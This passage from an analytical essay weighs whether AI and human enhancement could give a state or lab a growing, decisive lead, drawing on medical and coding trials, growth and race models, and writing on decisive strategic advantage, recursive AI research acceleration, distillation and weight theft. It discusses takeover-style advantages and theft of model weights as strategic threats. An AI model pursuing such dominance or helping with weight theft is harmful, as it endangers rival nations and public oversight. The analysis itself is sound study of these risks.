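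Medicine is a useful test because the participants are trained professionals and researchers can check the answers. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. Those working alone included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of cases, compared with 57.5 per cent for those who received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. Experience made no detectable difference to the benefit, though the trial was too small to rule one out.

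The doctors with AI first answered without it, and only 25.4 per cent of those answers were right. That is well below the other group's score, perhaps because the doctors with AI made less effort knowing that help was coming. So comparing the two groups is a better way to measure what AI added than comparing answers before and after its use.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier, less encouraging trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with their usual online resources, and some also used GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The control group in the kidney trial had no competing resources, which may partly explain why AI appeared to help more there. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country where doctors first took a course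 on using AI. Those with AI scored 71.4 per cent, and those without it scored 42.6 per cent.

The size of the advantage also depends on how the AI presents its advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians reading radiology cases scored 5 percentage points higher with a model's standard answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the study found large differences between formats. Two hospitals, or two armies, could gain very different amounts from the same model.

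### Evidence from software developers

Software companies record nearly everything their programmers produce, so they offer some of the best evidence of how much AI helps in ordinary work. Programmers' own impressions can be unreliable. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

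METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers now appeared to finish tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and 47 new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had therefore kept some tasks out of the experiment. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

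Company records show larger gains. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers for about four months. Those who adopted coding agents, which write and run code semi-independently, merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which is merged once accepted. This gain is on top of any from the simpler AI tools the engineers already had. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more value.

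An engineer's odds of trying an agent were also more than three times as high when over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it as when nobody had. A secret programme that forbade staff to discuss their tools could weaken this effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target, in June 2025, of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising as they gained experience. After ten months, the company came close to its target. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so most organisations should probably expect smaller gains.

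Most of the gain came in newer code, and old systems barely benefited. Each human reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and a growing number of reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so He and colleagues found no clear fall in quality. Still, a military organisation with old software and strict checking might see a much smaller gain than this company did.

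People's own estimates are higher than most of these measurements. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. But in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI estimated that seven of its staff would have needed 1.5 to 13 times as long without coding agents. The analysis counted only tasks for which they had used an agent, so the figures don't apply to anyone's whole job.

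### If AI multiplies effectiveness

The highest figures come from the AI companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect on the company's research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8 to the power of one half (the share of time spent coding), or about 2.8 times. Changing the assumption about how easily coding can substitute for other work hardly affects the answer.

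More code does not always mean more useful code, though. If AI writes almost twice as many lines for the same purpose, Kwa's estimate falls to about twofold. He settled on roughly 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic said in April that AI had come "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa and Anthropic could both be right, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites one estimate that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast.

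These gains are larger than the small advantages that JASON dismissed. The table uses JASON's formula for two armies of equal size.

| A's effectiveness relative to B's | Share of A's troops lost in winning | Extra troops B would need for a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 78% | 2.5% |
| 1.25 times | 55% | 12% |
| 2 times | 29% | 41% |
| 4 times | 13% | 100% |
| 8 times | 6% | 183% |

A side that doubled its soldiers' effectiveness would turn a ruinous draw into a victory with heavy losses. Quadrupling their effectiveness would bring victory with fairly light losses. Going from four times to eight would save far fewer additional lives, because fewer soldiers would still be dying. JASON's conclusion still holds for an army that is already far ahead, but it offers little reassurance to an army whose equal opponent has just become twice as effective.

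Kwa's formula suggests a way to estimate whether AI can double an army's effectiveness, although nobody has tested it on armies. Suppose AI makes planning and intelligence work eight times as productive. If that work accounts for half of what makes the army effective, the army becomes 2.8 times as effective. If it accounts for a tenth, the army becomes 8 to the power of 0.1, or 1.23, times as effective. Against an otherwise equal opponent, the first army would lose 20 per cent of its troops in winning and the second 57 per cent. Better planning and intelligence don't give an army more ammunition, fuel or trained infantry.

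Organizations whose work is mostly reading, writing and analysis, such as intelligence agencies and software companies, could gain much more than an infantry division. If the opponent's staff use an equally good AI, the advantage disappears.

### When people add nothing

In the kidney trial, doctors with AI beat doctors without it, but GPT-5 alone beat both groups, scoring 77.1 per cent. In the Goh trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, far more than the doctors using it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, where the human-AI pair did worse than the better partner alone by 0.35 standard deviations. These comparisons are a small part of the data and may not be typical, but an earlier analysis by the same researchers, covering mostly older kinds of AI, had a similar result.

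In that earlier work, the result of combining people with AI depended on which was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone when the people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. People can usually tell which suggestions to reject when they know more than their adviser, but they often reject good ones when they know less.

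In the kidney trial, doctors ignored nearly all of GPT-5's bad advice, but they also ignored about half the good advice that could have corrected their mistakes. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and the doctor accepted the correction in only 85 of them. In another 69 cases the doctor's first answer was right and GPT-5's suggestion was wrong, and the doctor switched to a wrong answer in only one.

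Suppose three intelligence services faced a task on which analysts and AI scored the same as the doctors and the model. A service without AI would be right 37 per cent of the time, one that gave AI to its analysts 57 per cent, and one that simply used the AI's answers 77 per cent. The second service would have a real advantage over the first and might take some trouble to hide it. But it would get only half the benefit the AI could offer, and the third service would be ahead of it without enhancing anyone. On such a task, success depends mostly on having the better AI and trusting it, so giving analysts a stimulant or an implant would waste money.

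An obvious remedy is to let each partner handle the cases it is better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although other differences between the experiments might explain that. Dividing the work case by case is hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. Always picking the right partner could have raised the AI's score from 68.9 to 77.8 per cent, but the actual combination reached 69.3 per cent. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

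People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7, when they received the model's two leading answers on questions where it was unsure. Xu and colleagues found that this happened mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, and seldom because they caught the AI's errors. This is disappointing if the reason for keeping a person in the loop is to catch errors.

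A person and an AI working together sometimes do better than either alone, even on tasks full of numbers. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. When a conventional planning algorithm passed its advice to a language model, which then advised a person, the team performed about 10 per cent better than the better of two alternatives: a person with the algorithm, or the language model with the algorithm.

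The medical results also come from tests in which doctors and the AI received unusually tidy written cases, each with one correct diagnosis and the relevant facts already collected. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of thousands of clinical studies. In that review, language models beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic and the clinicians were experienced. Many of those models are now old.

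Newer systems can gather the facts themselves, at least in simulations. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which Revell (2026) describes in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, works through a case step by step by simulating a panel of experts. It was right in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases, according to Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24. Generalist doctors were right in 22 per cent unaided and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent. Hospitals normally send the hardest cases to specialists, so the first comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work.

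Unlike a doctor, an intelligence officer faces an opponent who is trying to mislead the AI. That may be a good reason to keep a human check even when the AI does better in trials. But the officer would need some way to recognise when the AI had been fooled, and the evidence from doctors suggests this is difficult.

### Brain-computer interfaces for healthy users

JASON was unimpressed by brain-computer interfaces in 2008. Electrodes on the scalp could carry only tens of bits of information a minute, with an average accuracy of 88 per cent. Picking one letter out of 26 takes 4.7 bits, so 30 bits a minute amounts to about six letters. The user had to keep still, because even eye movements disturbed the signal. Williams saw no evident use for such a device in the field. Implanted electrodes gave a stronger signal but, surprisingly, had not produced better control.

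Implants have improved a lot since then, but even the paralysed man who used one at home communicated more slowly than a healthy person can talk. For an army, the useful comparison is between a BCI and the best ordinary tool, and the measured advantage of a BCI over that tool is still close to zero for healthy users.

JASON applied this test to a proposal for alerting soldiers to danger through a signal sent directly to the brain. Someone would still have to watch for the danger and send the signal, and it was hard to see what advantage the implant would have over an earphone. A BCI might help more if the user were a pilot whose hands and eyes were fully occupied, or if it could detect that the user's brain had noticed a threat before the user was aware of it. In 2008, DARPA was seeking an interface that could detect threats in this second way. JASON doubted that such a faint signal would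 stand out from other activity in a soldier's brain during combat.

The UCLA experiment showed that AI now makes weak brain signals much more useful. But the AI co-pilot relied on a camera to work out what the person wanted, and the same software could probably help someone using a joystick. If so, most of the advantage comes from the AI, and an army could get it without putting electrodes on anyone.

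## Does a lead grow, or do rivals catch up?

A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI has a better tool for its next round of work. Other enhancements could feed back in the same way, since a drug that helps chemists concentrate for longer would also help them look for the next drug. If this feedback is strong enough, a small early advantage in people's performance could grow large. But discoveries leak, and rivals can often copy in months what took years to find.

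### A model of the feedback loop

Let x stand for a side's research capability, and suppose that x grows at a rate set by its own level:

dx/dt = x^p

The exponent p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Two sides, A and B, follow the same equation, and A starts slightly ahead. If p equals 1, both grow by the same percentage each year, so the ratio of A's capability to B's stays constant. If p is below 1, percentage growth slows as capability rises, so B grows by the larger percentage and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If p is above 1, A grows by the larger percentage and the ratio rises without limit.

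With p = 2, the solution is x = 1/(c − t), where c is 1 divided by the starting capability. (The derivative of 1/(c − t) is 1/(c − t)², which is x².) If A starts at 1/3 and B at 1/3.5, then

xA = 1/(3 − t) and xB = 1/(3.5 − t)

The table gives A's capability divided by B's for these starting points, with two smaller exponents for comparison.

| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
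| 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 3.5 |

When p = 2, the formula makes A's capability infinite at t = 3. The model is unrealistic by that point, because A would run short of computers, electricity or things left to discover well before then.

If t is in years and p = 2, B reaches every level exactly six months after A. A's lead in capability still triples, because A achieves far more in six months at the end than at the beginning.

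The same figures would apply to a follower that did no research and copied everything A did half a year late. So when p is above 1, the gap widens even if B copies A at a fixed delay. To prevent that, B would have to copy faster as A sped up. If B had cut its delay to about five weeks by t = 2.8, A would be only 1.5 times as capable as B.

Nobody knows the value of p for human-enhancing AI, but we can say what it depends on. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the AI research loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, that work raises total research effort (which also depends on the computing power available for experiments), and more effort produces better AI. Suppose that doubling capability quadruples the work done but the number of chips stays the same. If work and chips matter equally, total effort only doubles, because the square root of 4 is 2. If the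 next doubling of capability needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes three quarters of the time, and p is above 1. If it needs three times as much effort, because the easy discoveries have already been made, it takes 50% longer, and p is below 1. A lead could therefore grow for some years and then shrink.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination", which is a much higher standard than winning a war. Mateusz quotes Bostrom's definition in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis.

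Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how long a technological lead would have to be to prove decisive. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year lead could have conquered everyone else. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if AI makes progress 10 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about four months. This is an argument by analogy, and Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian. In one of his comparisons, the Germany of 1939 goes back to fight the world of 1910, where it would soon have run out of imports and spare parts.

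In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, compared a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The two armies were of similar size, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, stealth and guided weapons. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that even months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

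Mateusz is doubtful, because the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three interventions as abject failures. Iraq is thus an example for both sides. The coalition's technology let it drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait very quickly in 1991, but better sensors were much less help after 2003, when the United States wanted a lasting political settlement. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be able to find and destroy even a nuclear arsenal, but nobody expects that of a headset or a better adviser for analysts.

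The weaker concept of a "major strategic advantage" fits human-enhancing AI better. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* takes the term from Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk. It means a lead well short of assured domination, which a state could get from AI much less capable than a superintelligence.

### An intelligence agency with a secret lead

Turchin argued that such a lead is most likely to arise in the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. He was writing about narrow AI, which excels at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence. A start-up can't do much with just a program that finds patterns in data. An agency that already has intercepted messages, large computers, thousands of mathematicians and the backing of a nuclear-armed state could use the same program to learn an enemy's secrets. It could also read everything civilian researchers publish while publishing nothing itself,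 so Turchin expected it always to be ahead of public knowledge.

Much of what Turchin described was human enhancement. He modeled it on Palantir, software that helps analysts search large databases for hidden connections. He imagined adding an assistant that transcribes a conversation as it happens, supplies relevant links and proposes ideas. He also mentioned search assistants with a simple brain-computer interface. He thought any decisive advantage gained this way would be temporary and might last no more than a year. He warned that using a smaller advantage would be riskier and could be more violent.

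Part of this now looks dated. Turchin relied on secret services' record of being ahead of civilians in processing data, but in 2026 private companies develop the strongest known models, and the Pentagon has contracts with several of them. An agency could still get more out of a model than other customers because it has information they lack. But its foreign rivals also have secret information, so this better supports a lead over companies than one over another superpower.

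A state might also be ahead without knowing it. In 1947, two years before its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic secret was no longer a secret, which gave the Americans reason to doubt the monopoly they still had. Turchin concluded that a state would first need better intelligence-gathering than its rivals, to see what they had. He thought the Allied codebreakers of the Second World War had probably known they were ahead, because if Germany had been as skilled, it would have realised the danger and switched to harder codes.

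That inference is less safe than it sounds, because an agency whose analysts suddenly become much better at reading a rival's messages learns how good its own tools are, but may not learn how good the rival's are. German naval codebreakers read British convoy messages for part of the war, and Britain went on using the cipher.

### Hoarding discoveries or trading them

Kokotajlo's essay also answered the common objection that one project can't pull ahead because the rest of the world always makes more discoveries than it does. He replied that a project which keeps its discoveries secret can still use everyone else's. Suppose ten laboratories each make 100 discoveries a year, and nine of them publish everything. After two years, each of the nine can use 1,800 discoveries. The tenth can use those plus its own 200, although the others together have made nine times as many discoveries as it has.

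In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, the nine publishing laboratories together make 900 discoveries a year, so 200 secrets give a lead of about 81 days. If everyone becomes ten times as fast, the same 200 secrets give a lead of eight days. The secretive laboratory also makes discoveries faster and can build up a new stock, but it has lost most of its original lead in time.

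Kokotajlo compared the situation to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. A leader whose progress depends mostly on public research is like the front car in that wind. Kokotajlo still thought that a company responsible for about 30 per cent of the important research at the start might get far enough ahead.

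Secrecy also costs money. A company that sells its technology can spend the income on chips and researchers, so one that sells nothing may fall behind despite knowing more. In 2019 Kokotajlo pointed out that investors and parent companies will cover losses for years. Google's parent was then doing so for DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. This argument is weaker if AI makes the whole economy grow quickly, because competitors with products to sell would soon have far more to spend. A company can also sell access to a model while keeping its design secret.

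States can keep AI to themselves more easily than companies can because they raise taxes. A defence ministry that gives its analysts a secret AI adviser doesn't need to earn anything from it, since taxes on other firms can fund it. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of fast but gradual progress Kokotajlo was using, accepted that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. According to the *Review*, he thought this much less plausible for a company.

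A state's lead depends partly on how long it can keep its discoveries from spreading. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs took blueprints and skills abroad anyway. An entire economy has far more people who could leak than a single laboratory does. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, yet it tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo thought leaks would not become 10 or 100 times as frequent just because research had become that much faster, since spies would still have to get hired and win people's trust. Rivals could pool their research and withhold it from the leader, but he expected this to be difficult because a secret is harder to keep when more laboratories share it.

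### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI research is the place to look for a compounding advantage, because its researchers work on the tool that enhances them. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored unusually well, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

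A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be right. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace.

METR, an evaluation group, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is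 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Outsiders can't check the rest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks a few pages about its methods could help competitors catch up.

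In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, worked out what doubling the pace of progress would imply for the researchers. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four without extra growth in computing power, algorithms must contribute three units, triple what they did before. Algorithmic research needs both people's work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output takes nine times as much work, because the square root of 9 is 3.

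Cotra estimated that researchers' productivity would have to rise four to nine times to double the pace, then raised her estimate to about ten because the accelerated research had already used up some of the easier ideas. Her figure depends heavily on the assumption that work and chips matter equally. If work matters more, a much smaller gain would be enough. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a gain of about twelve times, but other estimates are far lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early 2026, and Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers was around 2.5.

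There is also a simpler explanation for the acceleration. As *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out, OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may be the same improvement arriving later. OpenAI was ahead for a while after its own speed-up, and then Anthropic overtook it. On this reading, a discovery spread from one company to another, and the first company to have it did not keep its lead.

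Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. Epoch fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola (the shape that p = 2 produces), to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. But the study dates from April, and METR's conclusion about Anthropic also rests on later models and on evidence that Epoch did not have.

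### OpenAI's sudden improvement

In November OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the logarithmic measure OpenAI uses fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

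The ratio is so high partly because the earlier figure is so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI made its models more capable in those years mostly through the later stages of training. Another pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of unused computing power. That would produce a sudden drop in loss without any feedback loop. If so, the drop should soon slow, so the next few models will be a good test.

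Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of what a model can do. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss does not depend on this later training. He still calls loss an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

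How long a lead lasts depends partly on where progress comes from. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that better algorithms probably contributed at least half of it. A lead based mainly on algorithms could disappear much faster than one based on chips, because engineers who change jobs can take algorithms with them but not hardware.

The evidence suggests that progress has really accelerated at some companies and that AI is a substantial cause. The evidence that anyone's lead is growing is much weaker, because several companies are speeding up and their gains do not all come from AI. Davidson thinks the METR findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop AI from speeding up research at all, since progress has already roughly doubled. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and he thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable.

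### How followers catch up

When a company sells access to its model, competitors can open thousands of accounts, ask the model huge numbers of questions, and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts, and of getting around export controls by using smuggled American chips and data centres in South-East Asia. It estimates that American models are "at least several months ahead". Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in attributing their success to theft, though it acknowledges that they have world-class researchers.

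Outsiders can't distill a model they can't use. An army that kept its best AI adviser entirely to itself would be safe from distillation, but it would give up the income and experience that come from having many customers. This protection makes hoarding more attractive than it was when Kokotajlo wrote.

Some followers don't need to copy the leaders' models, because some developers give theirs away. These developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run or build on these "open-weight" models, as the makers of ChatBIT did. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders, so a small state can have an adviser nearly as good as those the leading companies sold earlier in the year. Developers could stop releasing such strong models, though. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories, which have released many of the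 open-weight models, now seem to be keeping their best ones private.

Stealing the weights would be faster still. In the growth model, a successful theft sets B's capability equal to A's, whatever p is and however long A has been ahead. Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories' security was poor enough for China to steal the key algorithms, or the weights of an AI that could carry out AI research itself. After the theft, a thief less cautious than the victim could overtake it. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would have to steal again when the victim built a better one.

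Chips are the hardest thing to copy. *2028* cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so an advantage in computing power compounds. It hopes that stricter controls could give the United States a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. A chip shortage can hold back a leader too, since a laboratory with ten times as many ideas but the same computers has to leave most of the ideas untested. But if both sides are short of chips, the one with more can test more of its ideas.

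A better model also doesn't guarantee better-performing people. *2028* concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces. An army that waits two years to approve new software could lose a six-month lead before any analyst uses the program. The follower might even benefit from waiting, if it could see which uses worked and skip the ones that failed.

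### Years of waiting in biology

Biological enhancement would compound much more slowly than AI. AI developers can use each new model to build the next within months, whereas a new neurological treatment takes about 11 years on average to win US approval. If a drug made scientists 10 per cent more productive, and they took 11 years to develop another just as good, their productivity would rise by less than 1 per cent a year. Genetic changes to embryos would take even longer than drugs, because the first people to have them would need 20 years or more to grow up and train as researchers.

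AI can speed up the search for a drug much more than the trials that follow. A state could get its first drug sooner by skipping some of those trials and accepting the injuries. But people would have to use each further drug for some time before scientists knew what it did, so the loop would remain slow compared with software.

The same delays protect a leader for a while, since a rival that starts five years later has to wait as well. This protection weakens once the leader starts using the drug. A rival that gets one tablet can identify the molecule, and it already knows that the leader thinks the drug is worth giving to its pilots. It can skip most of the search and begin its own safety tests the following week.

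## Why does the prospect of a lead make developers hurry?

Even a lead that rivals will erase within a few years can be worth hurrying for if the reward goes to whoever gets ahead first. When the whole reward depends on passing some point before the rival, a month's delay could mean losing all of it.

### Two powers, two technologies

Klerx (2025), in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, modelled two major powers that compete in AI and human enhancement at the same time. In each period a power has a budget of 1. It spends a share x on AI and a share y on enhancement, and x + y cannot exceed 1. Spending raises capability, which accumulates from one period to the next. In the one-period version, power A's payoff is

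U_A = α·1[AI_A − AI_B > Δ_AI] + β·1[HE_A − HE_B > Δ_HE] − C_A

HE stands for human enhancement, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So A receives α if its lead over B in AI exceeds the threshold Δ_AI, and β if its lead in enhancement exceeds Δ_HE, but nothing for smaller leads. It also pays C_A, the cost of its investments. B's payoff has the same form.

Klerx put no numbers into the model. Suppose each power either spends its whole budget on one technology or spends nothing. Klerx thinks increasing returns are realistic for both technologies, which would favour concentrating the money. Suppose also that a full budget costs 2 and buys one unit of capability, both thresholds are 0.5, and dominance is worth 6 in AI and 4 in enhancement.

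If both powers choose AI, neither leads and each gets −2. If A chooses AI and B chooses enhancement, each dominates one field, with A getting 4 and B getting 2. Neither then wants to change, so the two powers do well by dividing the technologies between them. But they may fail to agree on who takes which. If each has to guess what the other will choose, in equilibrium each picks AI 60 per cent of the time. They then pick the same technology, and waste their money, 52 per cent of the time.

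Klerx warned of something worse, a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides over-invest because each fears the other's advantage. But the payoff gives A no reason for that fear, because A loses nothing when B dominates. Suppose instead that a power loses 6 when its rival dominates AI and 4 when its rival dominates enhancement. The table gives A's result, then B's.

| | B spends nothing | B chooses AI | B chooses enhancement |
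|---|---|---|---|
| A spends nothing | 0, 0 | −6, 4 | −4, 2 |
| A chooses AI | 4, −6 | −2, −2 | 0, −4 |
| A chooses enhancement | 2, −4 | −4, 0 | −2, −2 |

AI is now the best choice for both A and B, whatever the other does. Each spends 2 and neither gets ahead, so both are worse off than if neither had spent anything. Neither develops enhancement, because each fears falling behind in AI, the more valuable field. Making the choice all-or-nothing probably exaggerates the waste, since a power that could spend half its budget on AI would stay within the threshold at half the cost.

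Klerx described several kinds of equilibrium, including one in which a technological leader commits itself first and the other power responds, but did not derive any of them. Klerx also suggested linking the two technologies, since AI could speed up drug discovery and cognitively enhanced scientists could speed up AI research, but left the link out of the equations. Including it could greatly increase the pressure to race in AI. If a full AI budget also produced 0.6 units of enhancement, a power that spent nothing would fall behind in both fields and lose 10 instead of 6. A rival that put everything into enhancement would lead in that field by only 0.4, too little to count as a lead.

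### How a tiny head start can end a race

A one-period model can't show when developers hurry or when they give up. Economists have studied those questions since the 1970s, mainly by modelling races for patents. In many early models, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends only on its current spending. No firm can get ahead, so all firms compete hard until one succeeds.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) takes past research into account, which completely changes the result. In its first model, two firms gain experience by doing research, and that experience raises their chance of a discovery. One firm starts a day before the other. Either firm would expect a profit if it were alone, but both would expect a loss if both stayed until the end.

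The late starter quits immediately. A firm's prospects improve as it gains experience, until staying in is worthwhile even against a competitor. The early starter reaches that point a day sooner and will not leave after that, while the late starter would still expect a loss and have to leave. Because the late starter can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for research that it will abandon. One day's head start therefore decides the race, even though the late starter could have made the discovery first by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues called this "ε-preemption", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

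If starting first deters all rivals, developers have reason to start very early. But this holds only if the late starter can see the leader, cannot overtake it, and will leave to avoid a financial loss. The last condition fits companies better than states, because a company that quits a patent race gets nothing, while a state that quits an arms race may be seriously harmed.

### When the follower can still overtake

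Overtaking is possible if the work has stages. In a second model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can start on the final one. A drug project is similar, because chemists must find a promising molecule before doctors can test it.

Suppose a finished drug is worth 100 to whichever of two laboratories completes it first. Testing costs 10 a year and succeeds at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and money loses 5 per cent of its value each year. If only one laboratory is testing a molecule, it expects a profit of (0.2 × 100 − 10) ÷ (0.05 + 0.2) = 40. If its rival is also testing one, its expected profit falls to 10 ÷ (0.05 + 0.4), or about 22.

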